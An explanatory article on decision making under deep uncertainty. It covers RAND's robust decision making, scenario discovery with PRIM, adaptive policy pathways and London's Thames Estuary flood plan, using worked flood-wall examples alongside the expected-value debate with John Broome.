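# Robust decision making under deep uncertainty and the philosophical debate about it

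## Deep uncertainty and the case against relying on one forecast

Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods for choosing long-term policies when people cannot determine or agree on how likely the possible futures are. Much of this work began at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute in California, and planners have since applied it to water supply, flood protection and climate policy. Analysts run a model over many possible futures, find where each plan fails, and look for plans that do acceptably in most futures or can be adjusted in time, rather than for the best plan under one forecast. Philosophers came to the subject late. In *Tough enough?*, written at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) tried to start a conversation between decision theorists and the engineers and operations researchers who use the methods.

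### A flood wall for a century

Take a coastal city that must decide how high to build a flood wall meant to last a hundred years, much as London has had to do along the Thames Estuary. Nobody knows how far the sea will rise in that time. The orthodox way to decide is expected value maximization: choosing the option with the highest probability-weighted average value, using one probability distribution. The planner lists the options and the possible futures, gives each future a probability (the probabilities must add up to one), and puts a value on the result of each option in each future. Then comes the arithmetic:

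expected value of a wall = sum, over all futures, of (probability of the future × value of the result in it)

The figures in this example are invented. Each entry is the price of the wall plus the flood damage it doesn't prevent, in billions of dollars.

| | Sea rises 0.5 m | Sea rises 1 m | Sea rises 2 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall built for 0.5 m | 1 | 11 | 41 |
| Wall built for 1 m | 2 | 2 | 32 |
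| Wall built for 2 m | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose the planner's best guess is 60 percent for the smallest rise, 35 percent for the middle one and 5 percent for the largest. The average costs are then 6.5, 3.5 and 5 billion, so the city should build the one-metre wall.

That result depends heavily on the 5 percent estimate. If p is the probability of a two-metre rise, the one-metre wall costs 2 + 30p billion on average, so the two-metre wall is cheaper once p passes 10 percent. At 30 percent, the one-metre wall costs 11 billion on average, against 5 billion for the taller one. Two competent oceanographers who put the probability at 5 and 15 percent would therefore favour different walls, and there may be no evidence to settle the matter before construction has to start.

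### What makes uncertainty deep

Most of the field uses the definition of deep uncertainty in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003). Uncertainty is deep when the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The city could face all three problems. Glaciologists may disagree about how ice sheets respond to warming, which leaves the probabilities unsettled, and residents may disagree about how much a flood in ninety years should weigh against a tax bill now.

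Deep uncertainty differs from ordinary risk. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921, and Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the distinction its standard form in 1957. In their version, each outcome has a known probability under risk, while under uncertainty the probabilities are unknown or not even meaningful. An insurer with decades of house-fire claims faces risk because it can use those claims to estimate the probability of a fire.

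*Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) replaced this two-way split with a scale. It defines uncertainty as any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism, and grades it by the size of the departure. Statistical uncertainty is the closest to certainty, and ordinary statistics can describe it adequately. An example would be uncertainty about next winter's highest tide, estimated from a long run of gauge readings. The next level is scenario uncertainty, in which analysts can give a range of possible outcomes but understand the mechanisms too poorly to put a probability on any of them. In recognized ignorance, they know neither the relationships nor the statistics, and have only a weak scientific basis for sketching scenarios. The last level is total ignorance, in which people do not even know that they do not know. Mogensen and Thorstad match statistical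 uncertainty to Luce and Raiffa's "risk" and scenario uncertainty to their "uncertainty", so deep uncertainty starts roughly where statistical uncertainty ends.

Walker and colleagues separate this scale from the question of where in a model the uncertainty lies. A planner can be confident about the inputs and parameters and still doubt the equations. They also warn that research does not always reduce uncertainty, since learning more about a complex process may show that it is more complicated than anyone had thought. Their framework takes the modeller's point of view and leaves out disagreement about how to value the results, which the RAND definition includes.

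The scale also has a gap near the top. A planner who can say that a probability is between 3 and 30 percent knows more than scenario uncertainty implies but less than statistical uncertainty requires. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an extra level for this case, imprecise statistical uncertainty. This level is important to the philosophical debate because much of that debate concerns admissible probabilities, the set of probability distributions that the evidence does not rule out.

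### From combat models to robust decision making

The RAND methods grew out of an argument about simulated war. In the early 1980s RAND put a lot of effort into computer models of combat meant to inform decisions about weapons and strategy, though everyone there knew the models were imperfect. In April 1982 Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands, and within days a British task force sailed for the South Atlantic. While the fleet was still at sea, RAND's sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the war, since the forces on both sides were now common knowledge. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for providing insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered what such insight could be worth if nobody trusted the model's predictions.

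*Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis* (Bankes 1992) tells a satirical story in which the Joint Chiefs of Staff commission the "penultimate" combat simulation. The wisest experts design it and a crack team programs it. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of input parameters, so its operators can run only a few cases. Then somebody finds that a small change in one input greatly changes the outcome of the battle. The project becomes too unwieldy to continue, and work begins at once on a successor.

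Bankes, a computer scientist at RAND, blamed such failures on a confusion between two uses of models, and his *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) drew the distinction that the field still uses. A consolidative model combines the known facts about a system and is then used as a substitute for it. Engineers can do this for an aircraft because they can check the model against measurements. Exploratory modelling means running a model under many different assumptions without treating any run as a prediction. Each run is a computational experiment that shows how the world would behave if a particular set of guesses were right.

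Bankes argued that a model that predicts nothing can still help people choose, because the useful product of a study is an argument, which the model runs support. An analyst might look for the worst cases of each option. They might also argue *a fortiori* that if the two-metre wall pays for itself even under the assumptions most favourable to its cheaper alternative, the city can build it without knowing which assumptions are true.

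Two other RAND analysts, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper, had meanwhile encountered the same problem in their policy work. They date the beginnings of robust decision making (RDM) to the early 1990s, when Lempert was working on climate change and Popper on eastern Europe's transition from communism to market economies. RDM is the RAND method that tests plans against many simulated futures and revises them where they fail. Bankes joined them as co-author of the 2003 book, which proposed asking which actions today would serve long-term interests instead of what the long-term future will bring.

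The book partly recounts failed attempts to predict the future. In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One foresaw that businesses would communicate by electric transmission, while another expected three hours to count as a long day's work, and nobody at the time could have known which of them to believe. Long-term forecasting remained difficult even with computers. The *Limits to Growth* study of the 1970s used a model called World3, which assumed exponential growth, fixed natural limits and delayed responses to scarcity, so its runs tended strongly to end in collapse. Economists objected that the model left out prices, so scarcity could not push people to economize or find substitutes. Other critics said that a late nineteenth-century analyst using the same model would have forecast a similar catastrophe for the twentieth century. Lempert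 and colleagues conclude that anyone can object that a long-term model omits some factor that will prove decisive, and that its builders cannot answer by comparing its forecasts with the data, because the data do not exist yet.

RDM has several related methods, including Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways and Info-Gap Decision Theory. The field has had a professional society, the Society for Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty, since December 2015. The society scheduled its 13th annual conference for 9–12 November 2026 in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, with sessions on coastal resilience, water, energy, health, security and artificial intelligence.

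### Agreeing on assumptions or agreeing on decisions

Lempert and colleagues call the orthodox procedure "predict-then-act", and later writers on RDM also call it "agree-on-assumptions", because the parties must settle the model and the probabilities before the analysis can rank any options. The RAND researchers grant that formal decision analysis is the only logically consistent basis for a decision where its assumptions hold. They also credit it with insights into climate policy, for instance about the trade-off between acting early and acting late. In a 2006 paper quoted by Mogensen and Thorstad, Lempert and three co-authors wrote that when risks are well defined, analysts "should clearly aim to identify optimal strategies".

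The objection to relying on one forecast concerns the long term. A radical invention or a political upheaval could dominate the next century, and nobody can know how likely either is. Polling experts does not solve this, because they consistently underestimate how likely they are to be surprised. A political problem seems at least as serious. When the evidence leaves the probabilities open, each party has a reason to favour the ones that support what it already wanted. In the flood-wall case, a property developer who dislikes the taller wall needs only to argue that a two-metre rise has less than a 10 percent chance, while a resident of the lowest street needs only to argue that the chance is higher, and they will spend years disputing the number.

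In "agree-on-decisions" analysis, the parties instead start from one or more plans, test them in many futures, learn under what conditions each plan fails, and only then discuss how seriously to take those conditions. People who cannot agree on a forecast may still agree on a plan. The developer and the resident, for example, might both accept a one-metre wall on foundations strong enough to carry a higher one later, although they expect different amounts of sea-level rise. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, still warns that seeking predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

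The practical complaints rest on a worry about rational choice itself, which Mogensen and Thorstad state more exactly than the RAND literature does. A policy that is best under a person's best-guess distribution may be far from best, or even catastrophic in expectation, under other distributions that the evidence also allows. If the evidence allows any probability from 3 to 30 percent for the two-metre rise, a planner who optimizes for 5 percent ignores the fact that 30 percent was also consistent with the evidence. Mogensen and Thorstad see a similar concern in how the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports its findings, using five levels of confidence and likelihood terms that stand for ranges of probability.

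### Broome's defence of expected value

In his 2012 book *Climate Matters*, which Mogensen and Thorstad quote, the Oxford philosopher John Broome concedes that the evidence about climate change does not fix all the probabilities. His advice is still to keep to expected value theory and "do your best with probabilities and values".

Broome (2013), in *A Small Chance of Disaster*, points out that maximizing expected value means taking unlikely futures into account, and that these can matter more than the likeliest one. A fire extinguisher can be worth buying even though the house will probably never catch fire, because the loss would be so large. He makes the same point about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gases. The published distributions he was looking at peaked between one and three degrees Celsius, but more than half of them gave a probability above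 5 percent to a figure over 6.7 degrees, and that unlikely outcome could matter more than the likeliest ones. Similarly, the two-metre flood wall already has the higher expected value at a probability of 11 percent, even though the city will most likely never need it.

So both sides of the quarrel worry about disasters. Broome's method also limits how much possible deaths count by weighting them by their probability. A one-in-a-hundred chance of billions of deaths comes to tens of millions of expected deaths, about the number he expects from the climate change that is likely, so the deaths in a catastrophe do not automatically outweigh everything else.

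In *Utilitarianism and Climate Change*, Broome argues that when the actual effect of an action is unknowable, there is good reason to go by the expected one. Cancelling one trip might prevent a hurricane a century from now or steer it onto a worse track, and nobody will ever find out which. But the climate is weather averaged over a long period, and repeated simulations can estimate the average effect of emitting less. This reasoning handles the hurricane well, but it works less well under deep uncertainty as RAND defines it, where the parties disagree about the model that produces the average. The economists Heal and Millner (2013), in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics*, think that climate change is a case of this kind and that the classical expected utility framework is of limited value for it.

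Broome's deeper reason for keeping expected utility theory is that it rests on axioms about consistent choice, each of which he finds sound. *Valuing Policies in Response to Climate Change* (Broome 2012) holds that these axioms are not confined to situations with objective probabilities. He calls the justification "not incontrovertible" and grants that there are genuine reasons for doubt, but he thinks the theory is nearer to the truth than its alternatives. A defender of DMDU can accept much of this and still object that consistency is easy to achieve here and does not settle what to build. A planner who assumes 5 percent and one who assumes 15 percent can both satisfy every axiom while building different walls.

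A strong reply from Broome's side is that the city has to build something. If it chooses the one-metre wall, it acts as though the chance of a two-metre rise were below 10 percent, whether or not anyone has said so, and people can at least criticize an explicit estimate. Lempert and colleagues would rather have the analyst work out how different the probabilities would need to be to change the conclusion, and show that threshold to the decision makers. The threshold is easier to defend than a point estimate, and the city can use it to decide which evidence is worth paying for. But on Broome's view, somebody still has to judge whether the chance is probably above or below 10 percent, and choose a wall accordingly.

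## How robust decision making tests a plan

Robust decision making applies the "agree-on-decisions" idea in a cycle. The group frames the problem, tests plans, and tests again each time it revises a plan. Here, a "future" means one complete set of values for a model's uncertain inputs, so each run of the model tests one plan in one future.

### Framing the problem

The first step usually produces a table called XLRM, which Lempert and colleagues used in their 2003 book. X stands for exogenous uncertainties, which decision makers cannot control, and L for policy levers, the actions they can take. R stands for the relationships that connect actions and uncertainties to results, normally expressed as a computer model, and M for the measures people will use to judge those results.

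An early application dealt with climate policy. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked whether a carbon tax (the stick) works better alone or together with subsidies for low-emission technology (the carrots). Economists generally favour an economy-wide carbon price, and technology subsidies have a mixed record. But a subsidy might help if buyers avoid a new technology because too few others have tried it. Their problem fits the table like this:

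| Part | In the carbon study |
|---|---|
| X: uncertainties | 30 inputs, including how fast new technologies get cheaper as more people adopt them, how quickly users learn from one another, and how much damage climate change does |
| L: levers | A carbon tax, a technology subsidy or both, with no action for comparison |
| R: relationships | A simulation in which many separate producers choose between high-, medium- and low-emission energy, linked to a simple model of economic growth |
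| M: measures | The present value of world economic output, and greenhouse gas emissions in the middle of the century |

The producers in the simulation have imperfect information. They learn about a technology by using it or by asking others who have, so each adoption makes the next one easier. The case for subsidies depends on this process, which standard economic models represent poorly.

### Running every plan in every future

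With thirty uncertain inputs, there are far too many combinations to test. Even if each input could take only two values, there would be more than a billion futures. Many studies therefore use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and draws one value from each slice. A fairly small sample then covers the whole range of every input, though not every combination.

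Robalino and Lempert instead took plausible ranges from the economics literature and required the model to reproduce economic growth and energy market shares from 1950 to 2000. They then used a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of candidates by repeated selection and recombination, to find the most varied inputs that met these conditions. This gave them 1,611 futures. Although all of them fitted the historical record, their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

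Running four policies in 1,611 futures takes 6,444 runs. The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the subsidy alone or no action, which quickly ruled out the last two. Choosing between the tax alone and the combination was harder, since each did better in some futures.

### What counts as doing well

For comparisons of this kind RDM often uses regret, the gap in a given future between a plan's result and the result of the best available plan. Absolute regret gives the gap in the original units. Relative regret gives it as a share of the best result:

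absolute regret = best result in that future − this plan's result

relative regret = absolute regret ÷ best result in that future

The figures in the next example are invented. Higher payoffs are better, and the number in brackets is the absolute regret.

| Plan | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 (0) | 60 (10) | 0 (60) |
| B | 80 (20) | 70 (0) | 50 (10) |
| C | 60 (40) | 60 (10) | 60 (0) |

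In future 3, plan A has a relative regret of 100 percent, because it earns nothing where C would have earned 60.

If the three futures have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the expected values are 78 for A, 74 for B and 60 for C, so an expected value maximizer picks A. If the probabilities are instead 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the expected values are 58, 68 and 60, so the maximizer picks B and ranks A last.

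An analyst who doesn't trust either set of probabilities might count the futures in which each plan does acceptably. If "acceptably" means a regret of at most 20, B passes in all three futures and the others in two each. If it means a payoff of at least 55, C passes in all three and the others in two each. If the minimum payoff is 65, C passes in none and B passes in the most, with two. Someone who looks only at the worst case would choose C, whose payoff never drops below 60.

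Another rule, the operations researcher Martin Starr's domain criterion, is to choose the option with the highest expected value under the largest share of possible probability distributions. If all the ways of dividing probability among the three futures count equally, that option is B, which comes first in about 64 percent of them, compared with 19 percent for A and 17 percent for C.

Analysts therefore have to choose a robustness measure, and in RDM they often do so with their clients when framing the problem. A fixed threshold makes sense for a water company that has to meet a legal standard of reliability. Regret suits people who face futures so different that no fixed standard would be fair across all of them. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain when such measures agree or disagree, and tested their framework on cases from Australia, Italy and the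 Netherlands. *How robust is a robust policy?* compares the policies for Europe's energy transition that rank best under five measures, and recommends that analysts use more than one. Using several measures is sensible, but it can't settle a case like the table above, where the measures disagree because they reflect different things a person might care about.

### Finding where a plan fails

Knowing that a plan fails in a tenth of the futures is not much use unless analysts can say what those futures have in common. Robalino and Lempert identified the important inputs by checking which correlated most strongly with emissions. RAND researchers later developed scenario discovery, in which an algorithm searches the runs for a few input ranges that describe the failures. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, defines a scenario as a region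 of the uncertain inputs with a behaviour of interest, typically poor policy performance. In RDM, a scenario is therefore a group of futures that analysts find after the runs instead of writing beforehand.

Most of them use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher published in 1999. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016) explain the method in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*. PRIM starts with a box that holds all the runs. For each numerical input, it considers cutting a thin slice off the top or bottom of the range, so nine inputs give 18 possible cuts. In the simplest version, it makes the cut that leaves the highest share of failures in the box, then repeats the process on the remaining runs. The method is "patient" because each cut typically removes only 5 or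 10 percent of the remaining runs, so no single early cut decides the outcome.

The result is a series of smaller and smaller boxes, from which the analyst has to choose. Two numbers guide the choice:

coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

A larger box contains more of the failures but also more of the runs in which the plan did fine. The analyst also wants a box that people can understand, which in practice means one that limits only a few inputs.

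Bryant and Lempert's 2010 article on scenario discovery used the example of a proposal that the United States get 25 percent of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. The policy question came from an earlier RAND study of what such a requirement would cost and which assumptions about technology and markets would make it expensive. *Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert 2008) presented that study. The US Energy Information Administration had produced a single estimate for motor fuel, an extra $68 billion of spending on a baseline of $496 billion. The RAND team instead ran a simple model of the two markets under 2,582 combinations of assumptions. The 2010 article's data set is smaller, with 882 runs and nine uncertain inputs. The policy was unacceptably expensive in 89 of those runs.

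EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for an open-source software package, applies PRIM to these data. Its boxes compare as follows:

| Box | Inputs limited | Runs inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0 | 882 | 89 | 100% | 10% |
| End of the peeling | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Chosen box | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
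| Chosen box without the biofuel cost limit | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |

The chosen box limits the production cost of biofuel, but this limit adds little. Without it the density is 72 percent, and 87 random runs at that density would contain 67 or more failures about 16 percent of the time. The tutorial therefore drops the limit. In the remaining scenario, the supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons, further biomass costs at least $150 a ton, and a 10 percent rise in fuel prices reduces drivers' demand by only about 2 to 4 percent. Legislators can discuss whether to worry about that combination without agreeing on the other six inputs.

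The 95 runs in this box leave 787 others, which contain the remaining 21 failures. A search for a second scenario among them finds none that qualifies, because the best score is 0.354 and the minimum is 0.8. The EMA Workbench tutorial calls this minimum a coverage threshold, but Kwakkel's *Source code for emat.workbench.analysis.prim* defines it as a density threshold. The score fits the source code's definition, because 17 failures in 48 runs gives 0.354 and no whole number out of 21 or 89 failures does. Either way, nearly a quarter of the failures remain without a simple description.

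The box may also be overfitted, meaning that it describes accidents of the sample. The tutorial checks for this by repeating the analysis on ten random halves of the data. The three main inputs appeared every time and the biofuel cost nine times out of ten, so this check supports the cost limit more strongly than the significance test did. *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), a set of slides, is less reassuring. It lists overfitting among PRIM's drawbacks, and in its resampling results for the same nine inputs, a shift in oil supply appeared as often as the drivers' response to price.

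PRIM is also limited to boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Suppose a plan fails when construction costs and interest rates are high in combination, so that more of one makes up for less of the other. The edge of the failure region is then a slanted line, and a box will either miss part of the region or include runs in which the plan succeeded. ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel (2026), in *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*, measured the effect on artificial data with a known correct answer. On a rectangle turned by 45 degrees, PRIM reached 79 percent coverage and 80 percent density. On a barbell shape, it found the two round ends but not the bar between them, with 68 percent coverage and 93 percent density.

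They also tried an algorithm that can make slanted cuts. It did only slightly better on the rectangle, with 80 percent coverage and 84 percent density, and its rules were weighted sums of inputs, which would be hard to explain. ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the algorithm of choice. But their comparison used two-dimensional shapes, and an analyst with thirty inputs cannot use a plot to see what the box has missed.

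### Weighing trade-offs and revising the plan

Once the group knows where each plan fails, it can ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one plan to another. In the carbon study, Robalino and Lempert had narrowed the thirty inputs to five. Four concerned obstacles to the spread of new technology, such as slow learning between users, and the fifth was the damage from climate change. They plotted regret for every pair of the five. The combined policy had lower and less variable regret almost everywhere. The tax alone did better only where the obstacles were minor, climate damage was small, or both.

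They then reduced the comparison to one chart whose axes are the probability of serious obstacles to adoption and the probability of high climate damage. The combined policy has the higher expected output over most of the chart. It outperforms the tax alone in more futures, sometimes by a large margin, and falls only slightly short in the others. A reader who gives either problem even a modest probability should prefer the combination. Like the 10 percent threshold for the flood wall, the boundary on the chart marks where the better choice changes, but it depends on two probabilities instead of one.

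Robalino and Lempert had closely examined only a handful of the inputs in reaching this conclusion, so they used a genetic algorithm to search the others for plausible futures that would overturn it. The search ran for most of the time they were writing the paper and found none. This is better evidence than another thousand random runs would have been, because the search was designed to find counterexamples.

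More often the group finds a weakness and changes the plan. For the renewable energy requirement, Lempert considered counting energy efficiency towards the target, lifting the limit on corn ethanol, and adding a safety valve, which typically relaxes a requirement when its costs pass a set level. Simply lowering the target could save a great deal of money but could also reduce the benefits. The group then tests each revised plan against the same futures, since a change that fixes one weakness can create another. Many revisions add signposts, which are developments to watch for and respond to later.

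### Letting a computer look for plans

In the method described so far, people supply the plans, which becomes difficult when a problem has several conflicting objectives. Many-objective versions of RDM use evolutionary algorithms to search for plans instead. The algorithm returns a set of plans in which none beats another on every objective. These plans go through the usual stress test, and the decision makers then choose among them.

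*On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three versions of the method on a standard test problem. A town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake, which tips into a lasting polluted state if the concentration gets too high. The town wants economic benefit, clean water, a low risk of tipping and no sudden policy changes. Many-objective robust decision making searches for plans that are best in one reference future. A multi-scenario version repeats the search in several difficult futures. Many-objective robust optimization scores every candidate plan over a set of futures during the search.

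Bartholomew and Kwakkel retested all the resulting plans in 10,000 futures. For plans with a fixed schedule of releases, they pooled the results and kept only those that no other plan beat on robustness. This left all 7 plans from robust optimization, 25 of the 291 from the multi-scenario version and 1 of the 90 from the original version. But the robust optimization plans performed worse in the reference future, with a combined score of 0.05, compared with 0.27 for the multi-scenario version and 0.28 for the original. Bartholomew and Kwakkel regard the multi-scenario version as the pragmatic compromise, and the computing time it needs as reasonable.

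Robust optimization did less well when the town could revise its releases only once every ten years. Its plans brought more economic benefit but polluted the lake too readily, probably because the search used a sample of just 50 futures in which aggressive plans happened to do well.

### When the futures or the model are wrong

A bigger sample would probably have removed that bias, but it cannot correct a badly chosen range. In the renewable energy data, cheap biomass varies between 450 and 1,000 million tons, and about 56 percent of that range falls inside the scarcity scenario. If the analysts had set the upper limit at 1,550 million tons, the share would have been 28 percent, and the policy would have looked safer even though nobody had learned anything about biomass. The percentage of futures in which a plan succeeds is therefore not the probability that it will succeed. Philosophers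 have asked whether counting futures nevertheless relies on a hidden probability judgment.

The line between success and failure matters in the same way. The count of 89 high-cost runs depends on somebody's decision about which costs were "unacceptably high", and a stricter limit would have produced more failures and perhaps a different box.

Errors in the model are harder to detect, since every run shares them. The renewable energy requirement was partly meant to create markets for new technology. Lempert notes that the model gave only a snapshot of 2025 and left out the incentive to develop new technologies, so no run could show one of the policy's main benefits. The carbon study included the spread of technology and varied the strength of the effect, so sceptics could see that the tax alone wins when the effect is weak. Exploratory modelling also allows analysts to run rival models side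 by side, but they have to think of those models first. A plan can pass every test because analysts left out the development that will ruin it.

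## Plans that adapt over time, and the evidence from use

One way to protect against developments that nobody modelled is to make a plan that people can change when they see one coming. An adaptive pathway is a planned sequence of actions with preset conditions for moving from one action to the next. In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) set out a ten-step method for designing such pathways and tried it on the Netherlands' water supply.

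### From tipping points to triggers

The method starts by defining success precisely enough for people to notice when a plan has stopped working. In the Dutch case, success meant no floods for a hundred years, a water shortage about once in ten years at most, and no harm to nature. The analysts compared this standard with what existing policy would achieve in several possible futures, then listed what the government could do where it fell short.

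Each action has an adaptation tipping point, the condition at which it no longer meets the goal. The date when that condition arrives is the action's sell-by date, and it differs from one future to another. It only has to be roughly right, for example 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. For the IJsselmeer, a lake that stores fresh water for much of the country, Haasnoot and colleagues estimated these dates:

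| Action | Sell-by date | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Let the lake's level vary more | 2030–2040 | Little or none |
| Raise the lake by 0.1 m with existing infrastructure | 2050–2060 | Little or none |
| Use water more efficiently in the regions | 2050–2070 | Low |
| Raise the lake by 0.6 m in spring | 2070–2090 | Low |
| Switch to crops that tolerate salt or drought | After 2100 | Moderate |
| Raise the lake by 1.1 m in spring | After 2100 | Moderate |

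The analysts then join the actions into pathways and draw them like a metro map. Each line is an action, and where it ends, the planner switches to another line. The analysts strike out sequences that make no sense, such as starting with the biggest construction project when it can wait and may prove unnecessary.

People can then choose a route that suits their values. Haasnoot and colleagues drew routes for three stylized outlooks: trust in government to control the water, priority for the environment and equity, and reliance on markets and technology. People with any of these outlooks could accept more efficient water use as the first step, so the government could begin without settling the larger disagreement.

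Finally, the planners choose signposts to monitor and the trigger values at which they will start the next action. They also take steps now to keep later actions possible, such as planning rules that leave room for a higher lake.

A trigger has to come before the tipping point because construction takes time. Suppose a city has a wall that suffices for 0.6 metres of sea-level rise, and a replacement takes 15 years to build. (These figures are invented.) The trigger is then:

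trigger level = tipping point − (rise per year × years of construction)

| | Sea rises 6 mm a year | Sea rises 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Wall stops being sufficient | Year 100 | Year 40 |
| Work must start | Year 85 | Year 25 |
| Sea-level rise when work starts | 0.51 m | 0.375 m |

If officials expect the slow path and set the trigger at 0.51 metres, but the sea follows the fast one, they start the new wall in year 34 and finish it in year 49, nine years too late. If they set the trigger at 0.375 metres and the sea rises slowly, they finish the wall more than 22 years before anyone needs it. Officials could watch the rate of rise as well as the level, but after five years the two paths are only 4.5 centimetres apart, and ordinary year-to-year variation could hide the difference.

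Haasnoot and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Peak river flows vary so much that climate change may not show in them for a long time, while sea level, population and land use change gradually and are easier to track. A good signpost may therefore be something other than the disaster people fear.

Their sell-by dates were also rough. No model of the Rhine delta was fast enough to test many actions across many futures, so they used expert judgment and earlier studies. They first estimated that existing policy would meet the target of one shortage in ten years for about 30 years, but newer model results suggested about 50 years for the same target.

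### What flexibility is worth

Adaptation can remove some of the quarrel over probabilities. Recall the city that had to choose between a one-metre and a two-metre wall, where one oceanographer put the chance of a two-metre rise at 5 percent and another at 15. Suppose that for an extra 0.5 billion dollars the city can give the one-metre wall stronger foundations, and that raising it later would cost 3 billion. If the city always raises it in time, the expected costs in billions are:

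| Plan | 5% chance of a 2 m rise | 15% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-metre wall | 3.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| Two-metre wall | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| One-metre wall that can be raised | 2.65 | 2.95 | 3.4 |

The two oceanographers now agree, but each reached that conclusion by maximizing expected value, so the advantage of flexibility is not an argument against the orthodox theory. Planners for the Thames Estuary used decision trees to analyse their sequence of choices, and Dutch analysts have used real options analysis, which puts a monetary value on being able to postpone or change an investment.

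The flexible plan relies on the weak assumption that the city will raise the wall in time. Let f be the chance that it fails to do so. With a 30 percent chance of a two-metre rise, the flexible plan costs 3.4 + 8.1f billion on average, so the two-metre wall is cheaper if f is above about 20 percent. A city with a record of postponing expensive projects might do better to build the two-metre wall while it has the money and the votes.

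Haasnoot and colleagues note that policymakers sometimes keep their targets vague, which makes it hard to show that an action has reached its tipping point. They call the political process a source of deep uncertainty, though they think a dry year can create support for measures that voters would otherwise resist. A related danger is lock-in, where an early choice makes a later one impossible or very expensive. This could happen if the city lets developers build on land that a higher wall would need.

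### The Thames Estuary plan

London has had an adaptive flood plan since 2012, produced by the Thames Estuary 2100 project. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river in the east of the city, closes against storm tides and unusually high tides. Walls and embankments upstream hold back ordinary tides. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* describes the project as supplementing traditional decision theory with ideas from decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU).

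The plan ties each major upgrade to a measurable threshold, and the work has to be complete before the estuary reaches it. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives these thresholds, with water levels in metres above the national reference level:

| Measure | Threshold | Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Closures of the Thames Barrier | 50 a year on average | Raise upstream defences by 0.5 m in each of two phases |
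| Water level at Southend with a 0.1% chance in any year | 5.24 m | Raise downstream defences by 0.3 or 0.6 m |
| Water level at the barrier with a 0.1% chance in any year | 6.5 m | Put the future barrier in place and raise downstream defences by another 1–1.5 m |

The limit of 50 closures exists because engineers need time to maintain the gates. None of these measures is a perfect signpost. Planners have to estimate the water level with a 0.1 percent annual chance because they can't read it off a gauge. Closures are easy to count, but the number depends partly on the operators' rules. The Environment Agency, the public body that manages the barrier, intends to stop closing it for smaller river floods, according to its *What needs to be done across the estuary*. The count could therefore fall while the sea keeps rising.

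Planners convert the thresholds into dates using projections of sea-level rise. According to the Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the first downstream upgrades are due by 2040, the first upstream ones by 2050 and the new or improved barrier by 2070. If the projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required heights will stay the same.

The agency has until 2040 to choose among seven options for the barrier. It could upgrade the existing one, with or without four areas for storing floodwater, or build a new one at either of two sites downstream. The other three options add a second set of gates and locks for ships, at the existing site or one of the new ones. These cost more, and current projections do not justify them, but the agency expects to need such a barrier by 2120 whatever it chooses first.

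Waiting to choose a barrier option has already been useful. The 2012 plan favoured either upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency reviewed the economics a decade later, the costs and benefits of the options had become much more similar, and it kept all of them open. According to the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the agency also moved the first upstream deadline from 2065 to 2050, and the date for choosing a barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. It raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. Yet the sea had risen about as fast as the original plan anticipated, according to Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023), so the planners had apparently misjudged how long the work would take more than how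 fast the sea would rise.

These corrections came from a scheduled review. Kwakkel and Haasnoot (2019), in *Supporting DMDU*, distinguish adaptive planning, in which observed developments trigger the next action, from planned adaptation, in which people revise a plan at fixed dates. London's plan combines thresholds with fixed dates. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out the schedule, with monitoring of the estuary every five years and an update of the plan every ten.

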